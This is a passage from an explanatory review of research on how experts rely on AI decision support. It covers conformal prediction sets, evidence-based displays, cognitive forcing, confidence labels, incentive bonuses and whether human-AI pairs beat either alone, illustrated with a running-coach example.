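|---|---|---|
| Under 3:10 | 4% | 10% |
| 3:10 to 3:20 | 78% | 31% |
| 3:20 to 3:30 | 12% | 27% |
| 3:30 to 3:40 | 4% | 20% |
| Over 3:40 | 2% | 12% |

Runner A's set has one band, 3:10 to 3:20. Runner B's has three, covering 3:10 to 3:40.

This works because, if the new runner is like the past 99, her error score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case her set includes the right band. In general, with n past cases and an accepted failure rate of α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Inaccurate probabilities from the tool make the sets longer, but the sets still include the right answer as often as intended.

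The guarantee applies to the average over many runners, not to each runner. Like a tool's overall accuracy, it can hide a weakness with first-timers. If two-thirds of runners are experienced, and the sets include the right band for 95% of them but only 80% of first-timers, the average is still 90%. The rate also depends on which 99 runners the club happened to have, and could easily be 87% or 93% by chance. If those runners raced on cool days and the new race is hot, the guarantee no longer holds.

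### People choosing from prediction sets

An expert given a set of possible answers still has to pick one, so the set's value depends on how well people choose. For *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people. These were lay people recruited online, though the paper calls them experts, and they sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories such as clock, bear and truck. Participants were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and the system's top answer was right 84.8% of the time.

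Participants who had to choose from the prediction set were more accurate than those who could also choose an answer outside it, across the whole range of settings that gave good results. Except on the easier photographs, people also did better with smaller sets, provided the set included the right answer.

If the sets include the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, the freedom to choose an answer outside them can help in at most five cases and can do harm in the other 95, so people can do better without it. These participants also had no information that the system lacked, unlike a coach who knows that a runner has a fever.

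*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal sets with fixed lists of three answers and with no help. The main experiment had 450 lay participants, 50 for each combination of task and type of help. They identified objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The researchers matched the conformal sets and the fixed lists so that both would include the right answer about equally often.

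| Task | System's top answer right | Average size of conformal set | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | People with help |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | System alone |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | System alone |

People with conformal sets, which vary in length, were more accurate than people with fixed lists of three answers on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained only one answer, which made them identical to an ordinary recommendation. No group saw only the system's top answer every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether either kind of list is better than a single recommendation. Someone who always chose the system's top answer on the emotions task would have beaten the people with conformal sets by eight percentage points, but participants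 couldn't do this because the lists didn't show which answer the system rated most likely.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the same omission makes it hard to say how an expert should use a set. Runner B's coach sees three bands but not their probabilities of 31%, 27% and 20%. The coach needs those probabilities to weigh the chance of each result against the damage from starting too fast, so a tool that has reliable probabilities should show them along with the set.

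Sets can also include answers that an expert would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the sets from three conformal methods with several experts' labels for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who repeatedly has to rule out implausible diagnoses may reasonably stop reading the sets.

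### Evidence for and against each option

A more radical proposal is to leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, describes two friends who give advice. Bluster announces the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives evidence for and against it. When Miller described them to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Miller argues that most decision-support systems resemble Bluster, and calls the approach that resembles Prudence evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven support.

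A doctor who receives a recommendation has to work out both what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's reasoning is sound. Miller thinks showing the doctor evidence about each possible diagnosis would keep their attention on the patient. It would also suit how experts work, since they think of a few likely answers and then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can make them fixate on one answer too early. Ordinary explanations may make this worse, because they usually give reasons for the recommended answer and against the rest.

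But the doctor still has to trust the system's evidence. A system that overlooks an important symptom can mislead a doctor without recommending anything, and the doctor may be less wary of something that looks like plain information. Miller proposes the method only for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where the expert has time to explore. That description fits planning a marathon but not choosing a play on fourth down.

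One way to measure the evidence is with likelihood ratios, as in the example of the radiologist and the AI. Suppose a fast half-marathon is four times as common among runners who go on to beat 3:30 as among those who don't, and a two-week gap in training is half as common. The weight of each piece of evidence is the logarithm of its ratio, which is positive for evidence in favour and negative for evidence against. If the two pieces are independent, their weights add up to log 4 + log ½ = log 2. A runner who had an even chance of beating 3:30 before the coach considered this evidence now has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that uses this method to show the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

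In an early test, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024, *Towards the New XAI*) found that people made more accurate decisions when they saw evidence for and against each hypothesis than when they saw either a recommendation or an explanation without a recommendation. People shown the evidence relied less on the system, but they also rejected slightly more good advice than people shown a recommendation.

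In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 lay participants in the UK sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence without a recommendation. The groups were about equally accurate, but those exploring evidence averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. For a radiologist reading 100 images, about 20 extra seconds per image would add roughly half an hour.

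Benk and Miller argue that the evidence display still had an advantage, because it didn't change how much evidence people required before saying yes. They measure this threshold as

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)],

where Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones has a threshold of 0. Someone who accepts 50% and 15% is about equally good at telling them apart, but has a threshold of 0.52 and so demands more evidence. Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no help, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. The evidence display lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance.

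This is weak evidence for hypothesis-driven support. The gap between 0.19 and 0.09 is small enough that it could be chance. People without help had a strict threshold, so lowering it a little wasn't necessarily harmful. Because the threshold didn't depend on participants' knowledge of the task, the researchers conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but none of the participants was a professional making a familiar decision.

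*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which 35 trauma clinicians from six US hospital systems judged whether simulated patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked without AI, with a display that summarised the patient's condition and highlighted abnormal findings, or with the same display plus recommendations at the end. The summary alone didn't significantly improve accuracy. With recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 80% higher than without AI, and the clinicians took no longer.

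The timing of the answers casts doubt on the idea that leaving out recommendations is a mistake. Many clinicians settled on their final answer before the recommendation appeared. Among those early answers, 64% were right in the cases that would later show a recommendation, compared with 55% in the cases with only a summary. The recommendations can't have caused that difference. Among the later answers, the figures were 68% and 65%.

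### Pilots choosing where to land

Support can also begin before there is a decision to make. A diversion is a flight that has to land somewhere other than its planned destination, and pilots prepare for one throughout a flight by keeping track of nearby airports. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots handle three diversions in a flight simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a tool:

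- The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and flying times once an emergency began.
- The recommendation version also ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended.
- The continuous version recommended nothing, but highlighted possible problems at each airport from normal flight onwards.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

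In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport. The tool favoured nearby Hanover but did not account for the other flights that would divert there. The researchers counted pilots as over-relying if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. One of the eight pilots with the plain version did so, compared with six with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both.

The increase from one over-reliant pilot to six was statistically significant. The six over-relied even though their screen showed several airports and up to three recommendations, so a ranked list doesn't by itself make experts look for what the system has missed. Only two pilots remembered the traffic, and both were among the three who ignored the recommendations and thought for themselves.

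*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a later summary of this research, reports that continuous support led to less over-reliance than recommendations did. With eight pilots in each group, the difference between six and four is too small to show this. The highlights could also mislead pilots. Berlin's slightly wet runway appeared in red, and some pilots found this hard to ignore even though they knew the runway was safe.

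Continuous support seemed to save time when pilots could prepare. In a scenario where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those with recommendations alone, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan, while the others had to check it from scratch. A running coach could prepare similarly by choosing a slower pace for a hot day before seeing the forecast.

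### Doctors choosing a treatment

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested three ways of presenting AI advice to 228 US critical care physicians. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating.

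| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation had the best results, although only its advantage over the options to avoid was statistically significant. The researchers had expected lists to protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more freedom. But physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs, and these nearby treatments were optimal much more often than distant ones. Physicians who saw options to consider were more likely to pick something from the list, whether the list was good or bad. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations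 with similar confidence."

The cases were deliberately difficult, and the AI did worse on them than the physicians did. A list from a better system might be more useful, because its second option would more often be right when its first was wrong. The specialists' ratings also can't show which patients would have survived.

This AI based its advice on the death rate for each treatment among the 100 most similar past patients. With 12 possible treatments, that is an average of about eight patients per treatment. One more death among eight patients raises the rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a table of predicted results can look far more precise than it is.

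Clinicians do act on such comparisons. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, one clinician used an interactive display to compare the risks of giving a drug that removes fluid with those of doing nothing, and chose the drug because the comparison favoured it. When the predicted risks were about the same, some clinicians concluded that no option was clearly better. This is useful because the doctor can then decide on other grounds, such as the patient's preferences.

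### Second opinions

Some clinicians in that study saw what most of their colleagues had done for similar patients. In one case, many clinicians were unsure whether to give fluids or blood-pressure drugs, but fluids were the choice of everyone who saw that most colleagues hadn't used the drugs. The majority may have been right, but a second opinion can apparently settle a decision as firmly as a recommendation.

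A second opinion is more useful if it tends to be wrong on different questions from the first. Suppose a tool and a second adviser are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the expert needs some other way to choose. If they are always wrong on the same questions, they never disagree, and their shared answer is right only 80% of the time.

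This arithmetic helps explain the results of three randomized experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024). When participants always saw a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation, they accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. A conflicting opinion casts doubt on right and wrong recommendations alike. When participants could choose when to ask another person, asking sometimes led them to accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. Perhaps they asked mostly when they already suspected a mistake.

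### How many options, and in what order

More options can make a decision harder. An influential experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that extra options also make doctors more likely to keep their existing plan. When the number of alternative treatments rose from one to two, the share of doctors who chose an alternative fell from 47% to 28%.

A larger trial found the opposite. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain asked for more opioid painkillers, and an alert suggested anti-inflammatory drugs instead. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative 44% of the time when they saw one and 62% when they saw two or more.

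In the opioid case, the share of physicians who chose an alternative rose from 31% when one was listed to 55% with two, then stayed about the same with three (59%) and four (55%). If physicians had been choosing at random, it would have kept rising, from 50% with one alternative to 80% with four. The researchers suggest that a list of similar drugs may act as a hint that the doctor should prescribe one of them. If so, designers can steer experts towards a choice by listing several versions of it. The trial doesn't show whether that improves care, because the researchers wrote the cases so that either choice was reasonable.

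The order of a list may also matter, especially under time pressure. In the heart attack scenario, many of the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study considered only the first airport in the table, Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 chose it. But it was also the nearest airport, so they had good reason to choose it wherever it appeared.

A club could tell these explanations apart by finding cases where the tool rates two paces as equally good and randomly choosing which to list first. If order has no effect, coaches will choose the pace listed first about half the time.

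## Interface and workflow changes meant to correct reliance

If a club can't make its tool more accurate, it can still change how coaches receive the advice. It could hide the predicted time until the coach has written down their own estimate, make the coach wait before accepting the prediction, show how uncertain the prediction is, or pay coaches to work out the time themselves.

A useful change has to make coaches better at telling right advice from wrong. Any of these changes might lead coaches to accept less wrong advice, but switching off the tool would do that too. Ben, the coach who scored 83 out of 100 with a tool's help, followed it in 80% of the disagreements where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. Suppose a compulsory pause lowered both rates by ten percentage points. He would accept one fewer wrong recommendation and two fewer right ones, so his score would fall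 to 82. He would follow wrong advice less often, but he would be no better at telling it from right advice, because the gap between the two rates would still be 50 points.

### When the advice appears

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with the X-ray, and the other eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The researchers took the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

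| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong advice followed | 38% | 34% |
| Gap | 58 points | 60 points |

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice led the radiologists to agree with the AI less often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The difference between the two drops in agreement is small enough to be chance. The AI was right on 94% of all findings. At that rate, the radiologists would lose about two correct diagnoses in every 100 by following less of the right advice, and gain about a quarter of one by following less of the wrong advice.

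The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Recording a diagnosis first may keep people from anchoring on the system's answer, but they can then anchor on their own. These radiologists also rated the AI as less useful than the other group did. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step didn't slow them down.

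Spillner and colleagues found the opposite effect when the advice was wrong in their experiment on student dropout. Participants who answered before seeing the recommendation had about 58% higher odds of ending up with the system's wrong answer than those who saw it immediately. Their overall agreement with the system rose much less, and that increase could be due to chance. This suggests that answering first made them worse at telling good advice from bad. But the system was wrong on only four of the 15 cases, so the result might depend on something unusual about those four students.

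The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to another view. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and may have had more reason to stand by their first answer than online participants judging Portuguese students. Explanations slightly raised reported trust when participants answered first and slightly lowered it when they saw the advice from the start, so designers can't assume that an explanation tested in one workflow will have the same effect in the other.

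*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors should see the opinion of a customised version of GPT-4 before or after forming their own. The 70 US clinicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the system's opinion first. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, using ordinary reference sources, and revised them after seeing the system's opinion. The system could also compare its analysis with the clinician's, listing where they disagreed and criticising each diagnosis.

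| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the system's opinion | 75% |
| Clinicians who saw it second | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw it first | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the system's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who saw it second, the score on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

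The trial doesn't separate results for correct and incorrect advice, so it can't show whether either order helped clinicians spot errors. With a system this accurate, clinicians could have improved just by following it more often. Their opinions of the tool don't answer this question either, because at least 95% of each group said they would use it in their daily work.

The trial also found that the clinicians' answers influenced the system. Clinicians who went first pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, although the system had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the system did. A second opinion is worth much less if the adviser has already seen the first, so a coach who tells a chatbot "I'm thinking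 3:30" and gets 3:29 back has learned very little. It would be safer to write the 3:30 on paper and give the chatbot only the training log. The clinicians used the system in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models may be less easily influenced.

### Making advice harder to accept

Asking for an answer first is one example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay participants. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. One group had no help, and two saw a simulated AI's suggestions and explanations at once.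 The other three used forcing designs:

- Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- Participants had to decide first, and could then revise.
- Participants had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing suggestions and explanations at once, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better without the AI. Less over-reliance doesn't by itself show that participants got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, since they could achieve it by ignoring the AI altogether.

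Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They found these designs harder to use, and liked and trusted them less. If a club let its coaches vote on the interface, they might therefore choose the one that leads them to accept the most wrong advice. But an unpopular interface isn't necessarily a good one, and coaches may stop using a tool that annoys them.

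Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the view that professionals in fields such as medicine and law may tolerate more friction than consumers do. That seems more plausible for a difficult diagnosis than for a long list of routine X-rays.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that cognitive forcing most helped people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. A pause gives a coach time to check the training log, but a coach who dislikes checking may not use the time to do so.

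*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that divides a complex task into steps and shows the user each one. The benefit depended on users making good decisions at the intermediate steps, and their reported trust in the system didn't change significantly. A coach using such a workflow could check separately whether the tool had the right races, the right weather and a sensible estimate of fitness, but this would help only if the coach could judge each of those.

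### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display shows the expert which recommendations to doubt. The confidence is well calibrated if, for example, recommendations rated 80% certain are right 80% of the time. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence by giving 184 lay participants 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own.

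The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. Its confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven, where it showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and it showed medium confidence on the other five. The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were helpful and by two points when they were misleading.

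Fregosi and colleagues report the effects on right and wrong advice as odds ratios. Converted into approximate shares, these give:

| AI's answer | Label | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | High confidence | Corrected about six in ten of their wrong answers |
| Right | Low confidence | Corrected about one in six of their wrong answers |
| Wrong | High confidence | Abandoned about one in three of their right answers |
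| Wrong | Low confidence | Abandoned about one in seven of their right answers |

Participants followed right advice far more often than wrong advice when the labels were helpful, but followed wrong advice more often when the labels were misleading. The same people saw both kinds of labels, so most of their apparent ability to tell right advice from wrong came from the labels and not from skill at spotting errors. Labels are still useful, because a coach who follows an accurate warning will make better decisions without knowing why the tool is unsure, but the benefit is limited by how well the display is calibrated.

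A real tool would probably bring a smaller gain. In the experiment, a helpful label was never wrong, but even a perfectly calibrated tool is wrong in one out of five cases when its stated confidence is 80%. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

Participants rated the advice almost as useful when the labels were misleading (2.09 on a four-point scale) as when they were helpful (2.21), although the gain in accuracy was ten times as large with helpful labels. They rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, so a supplier could get better reviews by making the tool sound more certain.

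Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial showed trained doctors following errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations, designed a follow-up that gives 72 physicians six written cases, the model's baseline accuracy, and colour-coded signals of its confidence. The accuracy figure can correct a doctor's overall level of reliance, but it is the same for every case. Only the colours could help doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and, as with the puzzle labels, they can do so only if they match the model's errors.

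Experts also need to know how likely they are to be right. A coach should follow a recommendation that has a 70% chance of being right if their own chance is 60%, but not if it is 85%. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) therefore estimated both the person's and the AI's chance of being right in each case. It tested three ways of using the estimates: displaying them, changing the workflow, and changing how the AI made its recommendation. Together, these reduced over-trust without causing under-trust and improved decisions. This is evidence that people became better at judging when to follow the AI. But to estimate an expert's chance of being right, a system needs records of many similar cases that the expert has already decided, and few coaches have enough.

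### Changing the support as trust changes

A display that suits one coach may not suit another, or may stop suiting the same coach after a run of bad predictions. *Adjust for Trust* asked people to rate their trust in a simulated AI after every decision, and used the rating to choose what to show next. One test recruited doctors online, with 20 in each group. Each doctor made 30 diagnoses, choosing from four options based on the symptoms of synthetic patients.

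When the doctors disagreed with the AI, their response depended heavily on how much they trusted it at the time. They switched to its wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected its right diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive version, doctors saw a short argument for the AI's diagnosis when their trust had fallen to 4 out of 10 or below, and reasons the diagnosis might be wrong when their trust was 9 or 10. The researchers tested each kind of support on the doctors and on two sets of lay participants answering science questions. Across the three groups, supporting arguments reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and counterarguments reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high.

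The study also adds the two error rates together. A lower sum means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, because 100 minus the sum is the gap between the percentages of right and wrong advice they accept. For example, if people reject 40% of right advice and accept 30% of wrong advice, the sum is 70 and the gap is 60 − 30 = 30 points. The sum fell in all three settings with both kinds of support. In a further test with a real language model and lay participants, it fell from 83.5 to 68.2 at moments of low or high trust, so the gap grew from 16.5 points to 31.8.

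These are the most encouraging results of any change described here, and the participants included doctors. Timing seems to matter, because doctors who saw a supporting argument with every recommendation made less accurate decisions than those who never saw one. But the analysis pools decisions, so much of the evidence about low trust may come from a few distrustful people. Averaging each person's results instead left most groups with fewer than ten people who had made enough decisions to be included.

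The researchers also tried slowing lay participants down. A ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message falsely saying that the AI was thinking didn't help.

In a working tool, it would be hard to determine when to intervene. Few coaches would rate their trust after every prediction, and the researchers' best estimates from people's past decisions had a correlation of only 0.51 with the ratings those people gave. High trust can also be justified. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a coach who rates it 9 out of 10 is well calibrated, and nearly all the counterarguments would be against correct predictions. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that future systems respond to the mismatch between trust and reliability instead of to trust alone.

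### Paying people to decide for themselves

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the trade-off between effort and reward as a rule. Someone who wants the best return for their effort will accept the advice when

P(system right) ≥ P(person right) − effort / (reward + penalty).

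Suppose a coach gains £10 from a right decision, loses £10 from a wrong one, and values the effort of working out an answer at £2. A right decision is worth £20 more than a wrong one, so avoiding the effort is worth 2/20, or ten percentage points of accuracy. A coach who would be right 80% of the time alone will therefore accept advice from any tool that is right at least 70% of the time. If the tool is right 75% of the time, accepting its advice is worth £5 on average and working alone is worth £4, so the coach accepts the advice even though the tool is less accurate than the coach.

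A bonus for right answers reached independently can cancel this effect. The bonus has to equal the effort divided by the coach's chance of being right, so here it is £2 / 0.8 = £2.50. The coach then gains from accepting the advice only if the tool is right at least 80% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues tried such bonuses on 180 online participants in the US, who had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or chose one themselves. The first group earned 6p for every right answer. The second earned 3p for every right answer, plus 3p if they had chosen it themselves. The third earned 3p for every right answer, plus 6p if they had chosen it themselves on a photograph where the AI had low confidence.

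| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice accepted where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Advice accepted where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Gap | 51 points | 14 points | 39 points |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance, but they reduced it most where the AI was better. Judged by the gap, they made people worse at choosing when to accept advice. The flat bonus also encouraged cheating. Some participants chose to answer for themselves, then entered the AI's answer to collect the extra money. The rate of self-entered answers that matched the AI's was 45% with the flat bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with none. Many of these matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants admitted to copying. Counting clicks on "accept" would miss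 these participants' reliance on the AI.

The targeted bonus produced the highest accuracy. Its largest gain, about 7.5 points, came on photographs where people were better than the AI. The paper reports these differences as statistically significant, but the overall difference was one point, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

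The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the flat bonus. A coach planning one marathon can take the extra time, but a clinic with fixed hours might diagnose fewer patients correctly.

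## Whether expert and system together beat either alone

A new interface can help coaches use a tool better and still leave their club with worse decisions than the tool would make alone. Ana, one of the two coaches who judged 100 runners, raised her score from 70 to 79 with the tool's help, but the tool alone scored 80. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call an improvement like Ana's "human augmentation". They use "synergy" only for a pair that beats both of its members, which is also called complementarity.

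If the law or professional ethics requires a person to decide, it makes sense to compare the expert using the system with the expert alone, because using the system alone isn't an option. If the system could decide alone and involving an expert makes the decisions less accurate, there needs to be another reason to involve one, such as having someone who is answerable to the patient.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that the answer an expert and a system reach together can differ from the answer either would give alone. If a coach first estimates a time of 3:30, the system advises 3:20, and the coach settles on 3:26, that final estimate may be closer to the result than either of the other two.

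### What complementarity requires

For a yes-or-no question, let a be the number of cases where only the expert is right, and b the number where only the system is right. If the expert keeps every answer that the system agrees with, the pair beats the system when

a × RSR > b × (1 − RAIR).

The left side is the number of right answers the expert keeps despite wrong advice, and the right side is the number of times the expert rejects good advice. Ben met this condition by 7 to 4, while Ana missed it by 9 to 10. The pair must also beat the expert working alone, which requires b × RAIR > a × (1 − RSR).

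If the expert and the system are equally accurate, the expert only has to follow right advice more often than wrong advice for the two together to beat either alone. A much stronger system leaves the expert little room for mistakes. Suppose a tool is right about 95 runners and a coach about 70, with only the coach right about 2 and only the tool right about 27. Even a coach who never abandoned a right answer could reject at most one of those 27 right recommendations and still beat the tool.

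A coach and a tool together can beat either alone only if they make different errors and the coach has some way to tell which is right when they disagree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 64 runners in 100 and they disagree about 32. A coach who settles the disagreements by tossing a coin is still right 80% of the time. If the more confident judgment is correct in three-quarters of the disagreements, a coach who follows it is right about 64 + 24 = 88 runners in 100.

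Steyvers and colleagues (2022) developed a mathematical model that combines a person's confidence with an AI's. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), their model implies conditions under which a person and an AI outperform a team of several people or several AIs. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the model's parameters are known, but a coach with 20 results a year has to guess how much weight to give the tool.

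When the answer is a number, a coach can gain by averaging their own estimate with the tool's, without knowing which is closer. Suppose the errors in predicted finish times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes for the coach and 8 minutes for the tool, and neither predicts too fast or too slow on average.

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight for the coach's prediction | Error with that weight | Error with equal weights |
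|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 6.2 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| 0.5 | 29% | 7.6 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0% | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes |

If the coach's errors and the tool's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the coach's prediction adds nothing, and a coach who averages the two predictions does worse than the tool alone. In general, averaging in the less accurate prediction helps only if the correlation is below the smaller error divided by the larger one, which here is 8/10.

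*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who uses advice perfectly. In this model, advice never makes decisions worse. It helps more when the system is more accurate, and less when the system's information overlaps with the person's or when the person is more expert. If advice does make people's decisions worse, the model implies that they are using it badly. One example is the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

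### The average result of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair and people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
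| Pair and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If one standard deviation were 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment, the average pair of person and system would do about seven points better than people alone and about three points worse than the person or system alone, whichever was better.

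One set of experiments in the analysis shows the reversal clearly, because the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same across tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time alone. The AI again scored 73%, and together they scored 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but even if people judged advice equally well, working with an AI could still beat either alone when the person is stronger and fall short of the AI when the AI is stronger. Suppose a coach who disagrees with a tool accepts half of its right advice and a fifth of its wrong advice. If only he is right about 20 runners and only the tool is right about 10, he gains five right answers and loses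 four, so he does better than he or the tool would alone. If only he is right about 10 and only the tool is right about 20, he gains ten and loses two, which still leaves him two short of the tool. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, so their reluctance to change their minds would do the most harm where the AI was stronger.

The kind of participant made no significant difference to whether a person and a system together beat the better of the two working alone. Some of the studies tested doctors, so this result doesn't support the idea that professionals avoid the problem. But experts in an experiment usually lack the private knowledge they would have at work, which is their best chance of improving on the system's recommendations.

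The type of task did matter. Pairs fell short by 0.27 when people chose from a set of options, but were ahead by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance (its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. A coach may therefore gain more from a tool that helps draft a training plan than from one that predicts whether a runner will beat 3:30.

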